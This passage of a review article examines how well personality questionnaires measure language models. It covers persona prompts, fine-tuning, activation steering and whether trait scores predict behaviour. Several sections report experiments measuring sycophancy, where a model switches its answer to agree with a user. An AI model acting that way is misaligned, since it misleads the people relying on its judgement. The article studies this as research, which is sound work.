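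The copies had different trait profiles, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the language of the corpora. They report, for example, that training on text with more imperative sentences makes a model score higher on extraversion. They call the link causal, but the corpora also differ in topic, vocabulary and other features, and 11 copies are too few to separate these influences. Researchers could test for causation by rewriting some sentences in one corpus as commands and training a model on each version. The scores may also be undependable, since Serapio-García and colleagues found almost no reliability in most of the base models they tested.

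Wang and colleagues also report that copies with weaker social traits did better on complex reasoning. However, all 11 copies scored below the original model on science and mathematics questions, so the extra training had reduced their ability somewhat. A corpus that damaged a copy more could have changed both its reasoning and its questionnaire answers.

### Setting a trait with adjectives

A persona prompt changes a model's instructions without changing the model itself. Serapio-García and colleagues tested how finely such a prompt can set a trait. They started with Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five traits, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. They matched these adjectives to the traits and facets of the IPIP-NEO, and a psychometrician then added adjectives to fill the gaps, for a total of 104.

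Adverbs turn each pair of adjectives into a scale with nine levels: extremely silent, very silent, silent, a bit silent, neither silent nor talkative, a bit talkative, talkative, very talkative, extremely talkative. To request level 8 of extraversion, the researchers put "very" before each high-extraversion adjective and added the list to a short biography. With an invented biography, such a prompt looks like this:

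> Answer the question below as the person in this description would: "I repair bicycles for a living. I grew up by the sea. I'm very friendly, very talkative, very bold, very assertive, very active, very energetic and very cheerful." Here is a statement: "I am the life of the party." How well does it fit you? Reply with one number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly).

For level 2, the list would begin "very unfriendly, very silent, very timid", and the rest would stay the same. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts, and each model answered all 300 IPIP-NEO items for each prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers set all five traits at once, each to the lowest or the highest level.

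The table gives the median scores at levels 1 and 9 for two of the traits. The last two columns show the distance between the level 1 and level 9 medians, averaged over all five traits. The largest possible distance is 4 points.

| Model | Extraversion, level 1 / 9 | Neuroticism, level 1 / 9 | Distance, one trait set | Distance, all five set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.02 / 4.90 | 1.27 / 4.60 | 3.54 | 2.52 |
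| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 / 4.98 | 1.15 / 4.77 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.38 / 4.43 | 1.84 / 3.74 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 1.67 / 4.12 | 1.62 / 3.66 | 2.01 | 0.62 |

Scores also generally rose with the requested level across the intermediate levels. Serapio-García and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a higher requested level always goes with a higher score. It averaged at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models, and for GPT-4o it was between 0.96 and 0.98 on every trait. But rank correlation ignores how much the scores change, so the 11 included Mistral 7B Instruct, whose scores moved by only 0.78 points on average between the lowest and highest levels.

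Prompting for one trait sometimes changed scores on others. In one version of Flan-PaLM, conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed the most when the prompt targeted a different trait. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect with a persona meant to have strong self-regulation. The conscientiousness score was a clearer sign of the persona than the self-regulation score was.

The same 2,250 descriptions also affected the social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the requested level of a trait and the software's rating of the posts ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 across the five traits. For Flan-PaLM 540B, it ranged from 0.47 for openness to 0.77 for agreeableness. Flan-PaLM's most common words included "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when it wrote as extremely neurotic characters, and it often used "happy" and "relaxing"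 when it wrote as extremely calm ones.

Some of this content came from the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that characters with extremely low openness expressed conservative political views, and suggested that biased training data might be responsible for such associations. But the low-openness prompt described the character as extremely socially conservative, so the model was following its instructions.

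A personality test that did not respond to such prompts would be useless, so these results count in favor of the inventories. They show that scores can distinguish between characters and rank them correctly, and that the larger models can connect a word like "talkative" with a statement about parties consistently over hundreds of items. They do not reveal a default character. GPT-4o's extraversion score can be 1.02 or 4.90 depending on one sentence in the prompt, and we cannot infer from either score what it would be without that sentence.

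Prompts control personality less precisely when the model has to express a trait in its own words. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku answer open questions as characters with trait levels from 1 to 5. A classifier built on GPT-4o judged the level from the text. When a text did not convey an intended middle level, it usually read as high or low instead. Neuroticism was the hardest trait to convey. Nearly half the texts had no detectable sign of it, and most models sounded calm even when the prompt asked for a highly neurotic character. The classifier agreed with human annotators least on this trait, so some of these failures may be classification errors. Still, calm characters would be expected if persona prompts don't fully override the low neuroticism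 that comes with post-training.

### How post-training changes the response to a persona

Models also learn during post-training how much a persona should affect their answers. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this using questions with two answers, A and B, instead of an inventory. They changed one of 57 persona attributes at a time, such as risk tolerance, and recorded the change in the log odds of answer A, log(p_A / p_B). They compared seven pairs of models before and after training.

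The simplest possibility is that training multiplies every persona effect by the same number. Suppose that making the persona more risk-tolerant raises a base model's probability of answer A from 50 to 60 percent, a change of 0.41 in the log odds. If training triples all persona effects, the same change of persona raises the probability from 50 to 77 percent.

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on three model families whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example replies. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. Multiplying all persona effects by the best single number left 63 to 97 percent of the error from assuming no change for supervised fine-tuning, but only 22 to 31 percent for DPO. This means that DPO mostly strengthened or weakened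 all persona effects together, while supervised fine-tuning changed them unevenly. In the OLMo-3 model, supervised fine-tuning strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of the persona's gender in all three question types.

The pattern of changes was also specific to each model. In 40 of 42 cases, the pattern from one model pair predicted the changes in another less accurately than a single multiplier did. A developer who has checked how a persona prompt works in one model would need to check again after switching models. The models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the study does not show whether inventory scores change in the same way.

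### Training a trait into the model

Fine-tuning can put a trait into a model's parameters, so the model can take the test without a persona in the prompt. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) created 100,000 dialogues based on how people express their personality in language, and used them for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make the replies of, say, a highly agreeable speaker more probable. DPO also trains it to make a contrasting reply less probable.

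Both training methods outperformed prompting on the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, and the correlations between traits came closer to those in people. Models also did better on reasoning tasks after training for high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion or low neuroticism. Li and colleagues point out that these traits have similar links to cognitive performance in people. A simpler explanation is that the models learned careful or careless habits from the dialogues along with the personality.

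Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, studied what happens when a model's training and instructions conflict. They used the thinking–feeling dimension of the Myers-Briggs indicator, on which "thinking" means deciding by logic and consistency and "feeling" means deciding by personal values and concern for others. Their dataset paired each of 12,159 instructions with a thinking-style reply and a feeling-style reply. To train the Feeling variant of a model, they marked the feeling-style reply as preferred, and they did the reverse for the Thinking variant.

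DPO trains on each pair by reducing the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the current model gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much departures from the original model count. The loss falls as the current model favors the preferred reply over the rejected one by more than the original did.

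Liu and colleagues then gave the models a 46-item questionnaire, with and without an instruction to use the opposite preference. The table shows the percentage of "feeling" answers.

| Model | Original | Feeling variant | Feeling variant, thinking prompt | Thinking variant | Thinking variant, feeling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63 | 83 | 11 | 39 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39 | 54 | 13 | 30 | 85 |
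| Qwen2.5 7B | 48 | 57 | 2 | 41 | 96 |

A one-sentence prompt almost completely overrode the training. With the thinking prompt, the Feeling variants gave at most three more "feeling" answers than the original models did with the same prompt.

The effects of training were still noticeable in other tasks, including interpreting indirect answers, choosing between gambles and bargaining. Liu and colleagues compared original models with trained variants given an opposing prompt. In 73.9 percent of 138 comparisons, they classified the effect of training as "retained", meaning that the prompt had not reversed its direction. This figure is somewhat inflated because it includes cases with no change at all. For example, both larger and smaller Llama models always chose the earlier of two payments, whatever their training or prompt. Excluding the roughly 26 comparisons of this kind lowers the share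 to about 68 percent.

The effects that remained could also be much weaker. In one task, models chose between two options resembling slot machines, one of which they had seen less often. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar option 74 percent of the time, and its Feeling variant chose it 31 percent of the time. With the thinking prompt, the gap narrowed, with the models choosing it 79 and 66 percent of the time.

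The training may have taught these models more than a preference for feeling over thinking. In one task that required a one-word label, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.1 8B followed the format in only 77 of 1,009 cases, compared with 580 for the original and 819 for the Thinking variant. Feeling variants also labeled indirect answers "unclear" more often. They may have picked up a wordier, more hesitant style from the training replies, which would affect many tasks without being a personality trait.

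Still, training is a better test of a questionnaire's validity than prompting. Liu and colleagues trained the variants on replies to ordinary instructions and then tested them with no persona. The questionnaire scores moved in the expected direction in all four models, so they reflected a change in the model itself. Some of the score changes were small, though. The Feeling variant of Qwen2.5 7B differed from the original on a net four answers out of 46.

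### Adding a trait to a model's activations

Researchers can also change the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the prompt or the parameters. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to these activations. Safety researchers use similar directions, known as persona vectors, to monitor models.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, steered all of the Big Five in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They found a direction for each trait as follows:

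1. They wrote 500 pairs of short texts per trait. Both texts in a pair described the same situation, but one had a high-trait reaction and the other a low-trait reaction.
2. They ran the texts through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once.
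3. They kept the features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction. The conscientiousness feature they eventually chose was active in 347 of the high-trait texts and 31 of the low-trait ones.
4. They steered the model with each remaining feature at several strengths. A language model and human experts checked whether its replies stayed coherent and moved along the trait.

The chosen features still distinguished the two kinds of reaction after the researchers had reworded the texts, so they did not depend on particular phrases. To steer, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations *h* at one layer with

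h′ = h + α φ w

where *w* is the feature's direction, φ is the highest activation the feature had reached while the autoencoder was training, and α sets the strength and sign. They used +1 to raise a trait and −1 to lower it.

The researchers tested the steered model on TRAIT, whose questions ask for advice in everyday situations. For comparison, they used a persona prompt and a simpler steering method, which steers along the average difference between activations for high-trait and low-trait texts. The table shows the percentage of high-trait choices among usable answers, first when they tried to lower the trait and then when they tried to raise it.

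| Trait | No change | Feature, lower / raise | Persona prompt, lower / raise | Average difference, lower / raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 52 | 52 / 54 | 40 / 62 | 35 / 61 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 83 / 90 | 82 / 86 | 76 / 72 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 40 / 66 | 21 / 57 | 14 / 30 |
| Agreeableness | 71 | 63 / 78 | 61 / 76 | 42 / 81 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 10 / 44 | 13 / 22 | 13 / 93 |

The average-difference method appears to raise neuroticism sharply, but only 14 percent of the answers in that condition were usable. With the single features, at least 94 percent of answers were usable for every trait. A change in score can therefore mean that steering has damaged the model, so testers need to report how many answers were usable.

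Zhang and colleagues conclude that their features can both raise and lower all five traits. The effect on openness, 2.7 points in total before rounding, is too small to support this. The persona prompt had a larger effect than the features on both openness and extraversion. The neuroticism result is more impressive, because the prompt barely raised that trait.

Steering shows that a particular internal feature can cause trait-related choices even when the instructions don't mention the trait. Neither a questionnaire nor a prompt can provide this evidence. Steering does not show that the same feature produces the model's default score, or that it would have the same effect in other models.

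### How long an assigned trait lasts

Most of these experiments test a character right after creating it. *Stable Personas* followed characters through 18-turn conversations, using seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The characters had low, moderate or high levels of symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a clinical condition rather than a Big Five trait. Each described a typical workday to a partner that asked simple, neutral questions.

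After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD scale, scored from 0 to 36, as the character. Three language models rated the conversation so far on the observer version of the scale. In a separate check on 20 workday stories, ratings by language models agreed closely with ratings by five psychologists.

| Character | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
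|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None assigned | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports hardly changed, but the symptoms became less visible to observers in the characters that had them. Observer ratings of the high-symptom character fell most in GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least in Claude, by 1.6 points.

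Some of the fading may not be real. The conversation could have drifted to topics that gave the character fewer chances to seem distracted, and a bland partner gave it little to react to. The raters also had more text to judge at each successive stage and agreed with each other less by the end.

The steady self-reports are easier to explain, because the model still had the character's description when it filled in the scale and could work out the right answers from it at turn 18 as well as at turn 6. A stable self-report score for an assigned character is therefore weak evidence that the model is still acting like that character.

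The models with no assigned character scored about 15 when they rated themselves, close to the scores of the moderate character, but observers saw almost no symptoms in what they wrote.

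## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

For most practical purposes, a mismatch between self-reports and behavior, like the one in the ADHD study, matters more than alpha or factor structure, because people who consult a model's profile want to know how the model will act. Studies of humans show how much prediction is reasonable to expect from a questionnaire.

### How well traits predict behavior in people

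Broad traits predict specific behaviors poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds 0.20 in people. Questions about a specific intention, such as whether someone plans to exercise this week, predict behavior much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47.

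Traits are supposed to describe behavior over many occasions, so it is fairer to compare them with an average of many acts. If a trait score has a correlation of *r* with each act, and any two acts have a correlation of *c* with each other, the correlation between the score and the average of *n* acts is

r_n = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If a questionnaire score correlates 0.20 with any single act, and the acts correlate 0.10 with one another, the score correlates 0.53 with the total of 20 acts. The chance events that affect each act largely cancel out, while the trait's small influence adds up. In practice the gain can be smaller. Job performance reflects months of behavior, yet its correlation with conscientiousness is only about 0.19.

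People's answers about imagined situations are also an unreliable guide to what they do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which real moral decisions differed greatly from answers to hypothetical ones, especially when the hypothetical question gave little context. So if a model's trait scores fail to predict one choice, its answers may still be no less reliable than a person's.

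### Cards, word lists, confidence and conformity

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and also tested whether questionnaire scores predict behavior. They gave the BFI, the self-regulation questionnaire and four tasks adapted from psychology to 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The card task measures risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and states how many are good, how many are bad and what each kind is worth. The model answers with how many cards to turn over. It earns points for every good card, but the first bad card deducts points and ends the game, so a higher number means more risk.

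In the social bias test, the model assigns each word in a list, such as "peace" or "violence", to one of two groups, such as Black and White. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

In the honesty task, the model answers factual questions, half of which contain made-up names. It gives each answer in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then show it the same answer and ask for its confidence again. They measure how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy and how much its two ratings differ.

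The last task measures sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma that has no agreed solution. It then receives the dilemma again with a comment from a user who prefers the opposite answer, and it counts as sycophantic if it changes its answer.

For each model, Han and colleagues estimated how each trait score related to each of the five measures, and checked whether the direction matched what they expected from research on people. About 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the expected direction, where chance would give 50 percent.

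More links were significant than the 5 percent or so expected by chance, so scores and behavior were not completely unrelated. But a link found in one group of models could not be relied on to hold in another. Higher agreeableness scores went with more sycophancy in the six large models, as expected from people, but with less sycophancy in the six small ones.

Only the largest Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, did clearly better than chance. Of the 28 links tested in each model, 23 (82 percent) ran in the same direction as in humans for Qwen3-235B, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4o and 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the links were independent coin flips, a result that good would occur about once in 2,200 tries, so testing 12 models would not explain it. However, the links are not independent, because a model's flattering scores tend to rise and fall together.

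This experiment is a weaker test of prediction than it seems, because its correlations compare 27 runs of the same model, while the human correlations compare different people. The runs differed only in temperature, random sampling and the system prompt, which was either blank, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions". None of these is likely to make a model much more agreeable in one run than in another, so there was little variation in the trait that could predict differences in behavior.

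### Questions about intentions

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, asked whether the Big Five was the wrong questionnaire to use. They gave the same four tasks to 11 models, some of them from the earlier experiment, along with questions based on the theory of planned behavior. This theory holds that a person's intention to do a specific thing depends on their attitude to it, on social pressure and on how much control they think they have. The questions are about the task itself, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

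In one version of the experiment, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, the task began in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers. The table shows the correlations between the answers and behavior. It also shows how consistent a model's answers were between the two versions, and how consistent its behavior was.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of answers | Consistency of behavior |
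|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The Big Five had no clear predictive value even under these favorable conditions. The best trait for each of those tasks had a correlation of 0.06 or 0.07, and only 3 of 88 links were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance.

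The 0.40 is not good evidence that models know their own tendencies, because the questions may have changed the behavior they were supposed to predict. Half of the questionnaires described one policy, such as avoiding losses, and half described its opposite. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. For sycophancy, the link between scores and behavior disappeared when the questions were asked in a separate conversation.

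The last two columns help explain why. Two measures cannot have a correlation much higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If we treat the consistency figures as rough reliabilities, the ceiling is

√(0.81 × 0.45) = 0.60

for honesty, 0.31 for cards and 0.71 for social bias. For sycophancy it is zero, because a model's behavior in one version said nothing about its behavior in the other. No questionnaire could have predicted it. For honesty, on the other hand, the observed 0.53 is close to the most that the measures allow.

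The figures for social bias are negative, so a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was associated with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a bias and fail. They count it as agreement with theory, but a developer who relied on a model's stated intention to predict its answers would be misled.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier experiment, fell from 0.72 to −0.14, so its earlier success does not seem to come from a general ability to describe its own behavior.

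### Advice in everyday dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests for advice, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than card games are. Their method, called STAR, started with 260 statements from questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They discarded those they could not turn into advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155 as recommendations. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became a recommendation to do so.

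A language model then wrote 16 situational judgment tests for each statement. In one, a user has found a cheap trip to Iceland in a sale that ends in five minutes, but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Booking is the impulsive choice and waiting is the cautious one. Three people checked that each dilemma was real and matched its statement, which left 2,262 tests. Ten other people then chose the action they preferred.

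Each of the 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, and another model identified which action it had recommended. The models also rated their agreement with the original recommendations from 1 to 7. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' answers only on dilemmas where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, because a model might recommend an action that nearly everyone prefers, regardless of its usual tendency.

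All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems, because the dilemmas include hard cases written to make both actions attractive. A generally cautious person could reasonably choose the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas, and a rating of 4 on the scale doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage of impulsive choices.

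The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on matching the two scales. The models that rated themselves highest on a trait were often not the ones that showed it most in their advice. A model that agreed more strongly with one recommendation than another also did not reliably follow it more often, and for several traits it tended to follow it less.

The models gave consistent advice. Even when people were evenly divided, a model's 20 answers agreed with each other more than 91 percent of the time on average. Answers from ten models agreed at least 83 percent of the time. The models therefore have strong tendencies in particular dilemmas, but they share many of these tendencies, which leaves fewer differences between models for a questionnaire to predict.

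The prompt also limited replies to two sentences and prohibited recommending both actions, because models otherwise tended to hedge. The results therefore describe what a model says to a user who insists on a clear answer, whereas a cautious model might normally show its caution by hedging.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) examines a similar gap between moral beliefs and actions. It asked models to rate how well each of 40 short portraits of people's values matched the model's own decision-making. Summarizing recent research on such gaps, Zhao and colleagues report that what models say about their traits correlates only weakly with their choices in realistic scenarios, and more weakly than it does in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality and recommends replacing abstract questionnaires with behavioral tests that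 resemble the model's real tasks.

### Replies to real users

Song and colleagues, who also rewrote questionnaire items to disguise the traits they measure, compared models' scores on established questionnaires with their replies to real requests. They used 104 requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had taken short personality and values tests. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to say it matched their thinking.

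The researchers then calculated the probability that each of eight open models would produce each reply. They ranked the five traits within each model by how probable the matching replies were, and compared this ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire answers. The rankings from the 44-item and 10-item versions of the BFI had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with each other. The ranking based on replies had a correlation of 0.26 with the one from the longer version and 0.11 with the one from the shorter version.

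Correlations for single models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 on the longer version, but a correlation based on only five ranked traits is very imprecise. Correlations between unrelated rankings of five traits have a standard deviation of 0.5, so even an average over eight independent models would have a standard error of about 0.18. The average of 0.26 is therefore compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. Song and colleagues also measured ten values and found similar results, with correlations of about 0.3 between questionnaires and replies and 0.74 between two questionnaires.

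The same questionnaires did predict which replies people identified with, even for participants whose data had not contributed to the labels, so the replies and the questionnaires have something in common. But rating how well a reply matches your thinking is another self-report, so this result doesn't show that people's scores predict what they would write.

Post-training also raised models' questionnaire scores for prosocial values much more consistently than the corresponding scores based on their replies. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores based on replies rose in 7 and fell in 5.

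Questions about human life that don't suit models can't fully explain these gaps. Contreras still found a gap with items written about chatbot behavior, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no link between self-reported extraversion and energetic language in records of agents at work.

### Personas that change answers more than choices

Correlations depend on how much scores happen to vary, but an experimenter can create variation with a persona prompt. Han and colleagues told models to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", or something similar, and measured both BFI agreeableness and sycophancy. They then used logistic regression to test how well each measure predicted whether a model had received the persona.

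A rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03), which was not statistically significant. Similarly, a persona meant to strengthen self-regulation raised the self-regulation score but had no significant effect on the number of cards turned over.

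The sycophancy result depended somewhat on the persona's wording. Across three wordings, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The highest value was significant and would multiply the odds of sycophancy by about 1.4, so an agreeable persona can somewhat affect sycophancy, though far less than it affects questionnaire scores.

*ActTraitBench* (2026) also found, in 14 models, that self-reports matched an assigned personality profile more closely than decisions did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's self-reports differed from the profile by 0.12 on average, and its decisions by 0.55. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the differences were 0.31 and 0.54. Without a persona, nine of the models showed more openness in their decisions than in their self-reports, so the self-reports were not always flattering.

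Kocielnik and colleagues replaced their small changes in settings with 30 varied character descriptions. The models' self-reports generally became more consistent between conversations, but no model showed a new link between its self-reports and its behavior. The link for honesty weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

Song and colleagues gave seven models demographic personas, such as an older or a politically conservative person, and compared the resulting changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. On the 40-item values questionnaire, 62 of 80 changes went in the same direction as the human differences. In the probabilities the models assigned to everyday replies, 40 of 80 did, the number expected by chance. A researcher who checked such a persona with a questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the model also advised people as a member of that group would.

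### Why readers can recognize a persona that hardly affects choices

These results seem to conflict with how well persona prompts work in free text. In the experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues, software could detect the requested trait levels in GPT-4o's social media posts. Han and colleagues acknowledge research in which human readers often recognized the intended character.

A post of several sentences gives a model many chances to use friendly or anxious words. The card task accepts only a number, and the sycophancy task only yes or no, so neither can record an agreeable manner. If a model gently told a user that they were wrong, its tone would fit an agreeable persona, but the sycophancy task would record the same "no" as it would from a blunt character.

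We expect people's manner and choices to be related because both come from the same lasting motives and habits. A model that has learned to write like an agreeable person may not have learned to make the choices that person would make. Researchers could test this by letting models answer the same dilemmas at length, then scoring the tone and the decision separately. If giving a model a persona changed only its tone, a questionnaire could still be useful for choosing a chatbot's tone, but not for predicting whether it gives in to users.

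Training and steering can change a model's choices. In the study of thinking and feeling styles, training changed how models gambled and bargained, often even when a prompt requested the opposite style. Zhang and colleagues changed a model's choices in everyday scenarios by steering its activations. On tests of social ability, the same steering had benefits and drawbacks that resembled those of the traits in people. Something inside that model can therefore influence both its trait-related answers and its other behavior, though an ordinary questionnaire score may not measure it.

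### Unsuitable tasks and too few models

The tasks may explain some of the null results. In the card task, the model is told to maximize its points, so there is a correct answer. Suppose 29 good cards are worth 10 points each and 3 bad ones lose 25 points each. Turning over another card is worthwhile as long as ten times the number of good cards left exceeds 3 × 25, or 75. With eight good cards left the product is 80, and with seven it is 70, so the best choice is to turn over 22 cards. A model that can do this calculation should answer 22 regardless of its risk tolerance. Results on the honesty task similarly depend on a model's knowledge and how well it estimates its own accuracy.

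The bias task also differs from the human original, which measures how quickly people sort words, making their answers hard to control. A model that sorts words into racial groups in plain text may recognize the task's purpose and give balanced answers. Sycophancy is more relevant to chatbots, but Kocielnik and colleagues' results show that scores on a single version of the sycophancy test can be too unstable to predict.

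Some of the expectations about how people behave are debatable too. Han and colleagues expected self-regulation to go with more sycophancy, reasoning that effective flattery takes self-control. A model that shows the opposite pattern may still be behaving like a person with that trait.

Existing studies also compare too few models to detect weak correlations reliably. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, the usual upper limit for people, a study would need nearly 200 independent models, and models from the same company are not fully independent. The existing studies therefore cannot rule out that trait scores predict differences in behavior between models about as well as they do between people.

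Even a correlation of 0.20 between questionnaire scores and behavior would be little help to a developer choosing among a few models, because it leaves 96 percent of the variation in behavior unexplained. Employers accept weak predictors because they cannot watch an applicant do the job a thousand times before hiring, but a developer can give each model a thousand dilemmas and count how often it gives in to the user.

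## Personality judged by observers or from behavior records

A developer can count how often a model gives in to users without asking the model to describe itself. Researchers have also tried to measure broader traits without self-report, either by having an observer rate a model's writing or by calculating scores from records of its work.

### Interviews and open questions

In 2022, Karra and colleagues collected free-text replies to Big Five statements and classified them with a second model. Later researchers developed this method into an interview. *InCharacter* (2024) uses a judge model to infer the traits of role-playing chatbots from psychological interviews, to check whether each chatbot is faithful to its assigned character. Zhao and colleagues cite it as an example of observer rating.

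Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, used open questions to avoid a weakness of rating scales. When they gave the BFI with its answer options in reverse order, the two sets of answers had a weighted kappa of only 0.401. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighted version gives partial credit for close ratings, such as a 4 and a 5.

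Zheng and colleagues rewrote the BFI items as open questions about language use and had psychologists review them. The tested model answers in its own words, and a second model, the "AI rater", converts the answers into trait scores. Zheng and colleagues report that the scores are reliable and that models have distinct traits. But they adapted their prompts, including the character descriptions, from Serapio-García and colleagues, so their reliability results may not apply to a model's default character.

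A model that sees no answer options cannot favor one of them, but the rater still has to choose a number and may favor high ones. If the same rater scores every model and its bias is constant, the models' ranking doesn't change, but they all look more agreeable or open compared with people who filled in a questionnaire. Open answers can also still contain self-reports. If a model writes that it always considers other people's feelings, the rater may give it credit for the claim as well as for the way it writes.

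### People and chatbots rate the same texts

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared self-reports with observer ratings in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to *Chatbots with personality?* from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, they gave 70 people and seven models personality questionnaires and open questions in German. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 2, Orca 2, Phi-3 and Llama 3. The open questions asked about interests, hopes for the future and typical behavior under stress. Each model answered ten times, which gave 70 texts by models and 70 by people.

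On the questionnaires, the models described themselves fairly consistently, and rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people rated themselves. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' traits from the texts alone. The human raters scored the models higher than the human writers on every trait examined, especially emotional stability.

The flattering profile appeared in observer ratings as well as in self-reports, but the two are not independent because the raters were reading the models' self-descriptions. A model that claims to stay calm under pressure will probably be rated high on emotional stability. Friends who rate a person have seen how that person behaves, so rating a model's conversations on unrelated topics would be closer to what they do.

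Style may also have affected the ratings. The human raters correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a text 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They mainly cited the AI texts' length and stilted, technical or analytical language as clues. A long text offers more evidence of almost any good quality, and an analytical tone can make the writer sound emotionally stable. Raters who recognized a chatbot might also have expected it to be calm. Researchers could test these explanations by having people rate versions of the texts with equal length and similar style.

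The chatbots identified the authors less accurately, at 67 percent, though Gemma and Gemini did about as well as the average person. The chatbots also rated the human authors higher than the human raters did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. A study that used chatbots to rate models and people to rate other people could therefore find a difference between models and people that came from the raters.

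### Errors that model judges share

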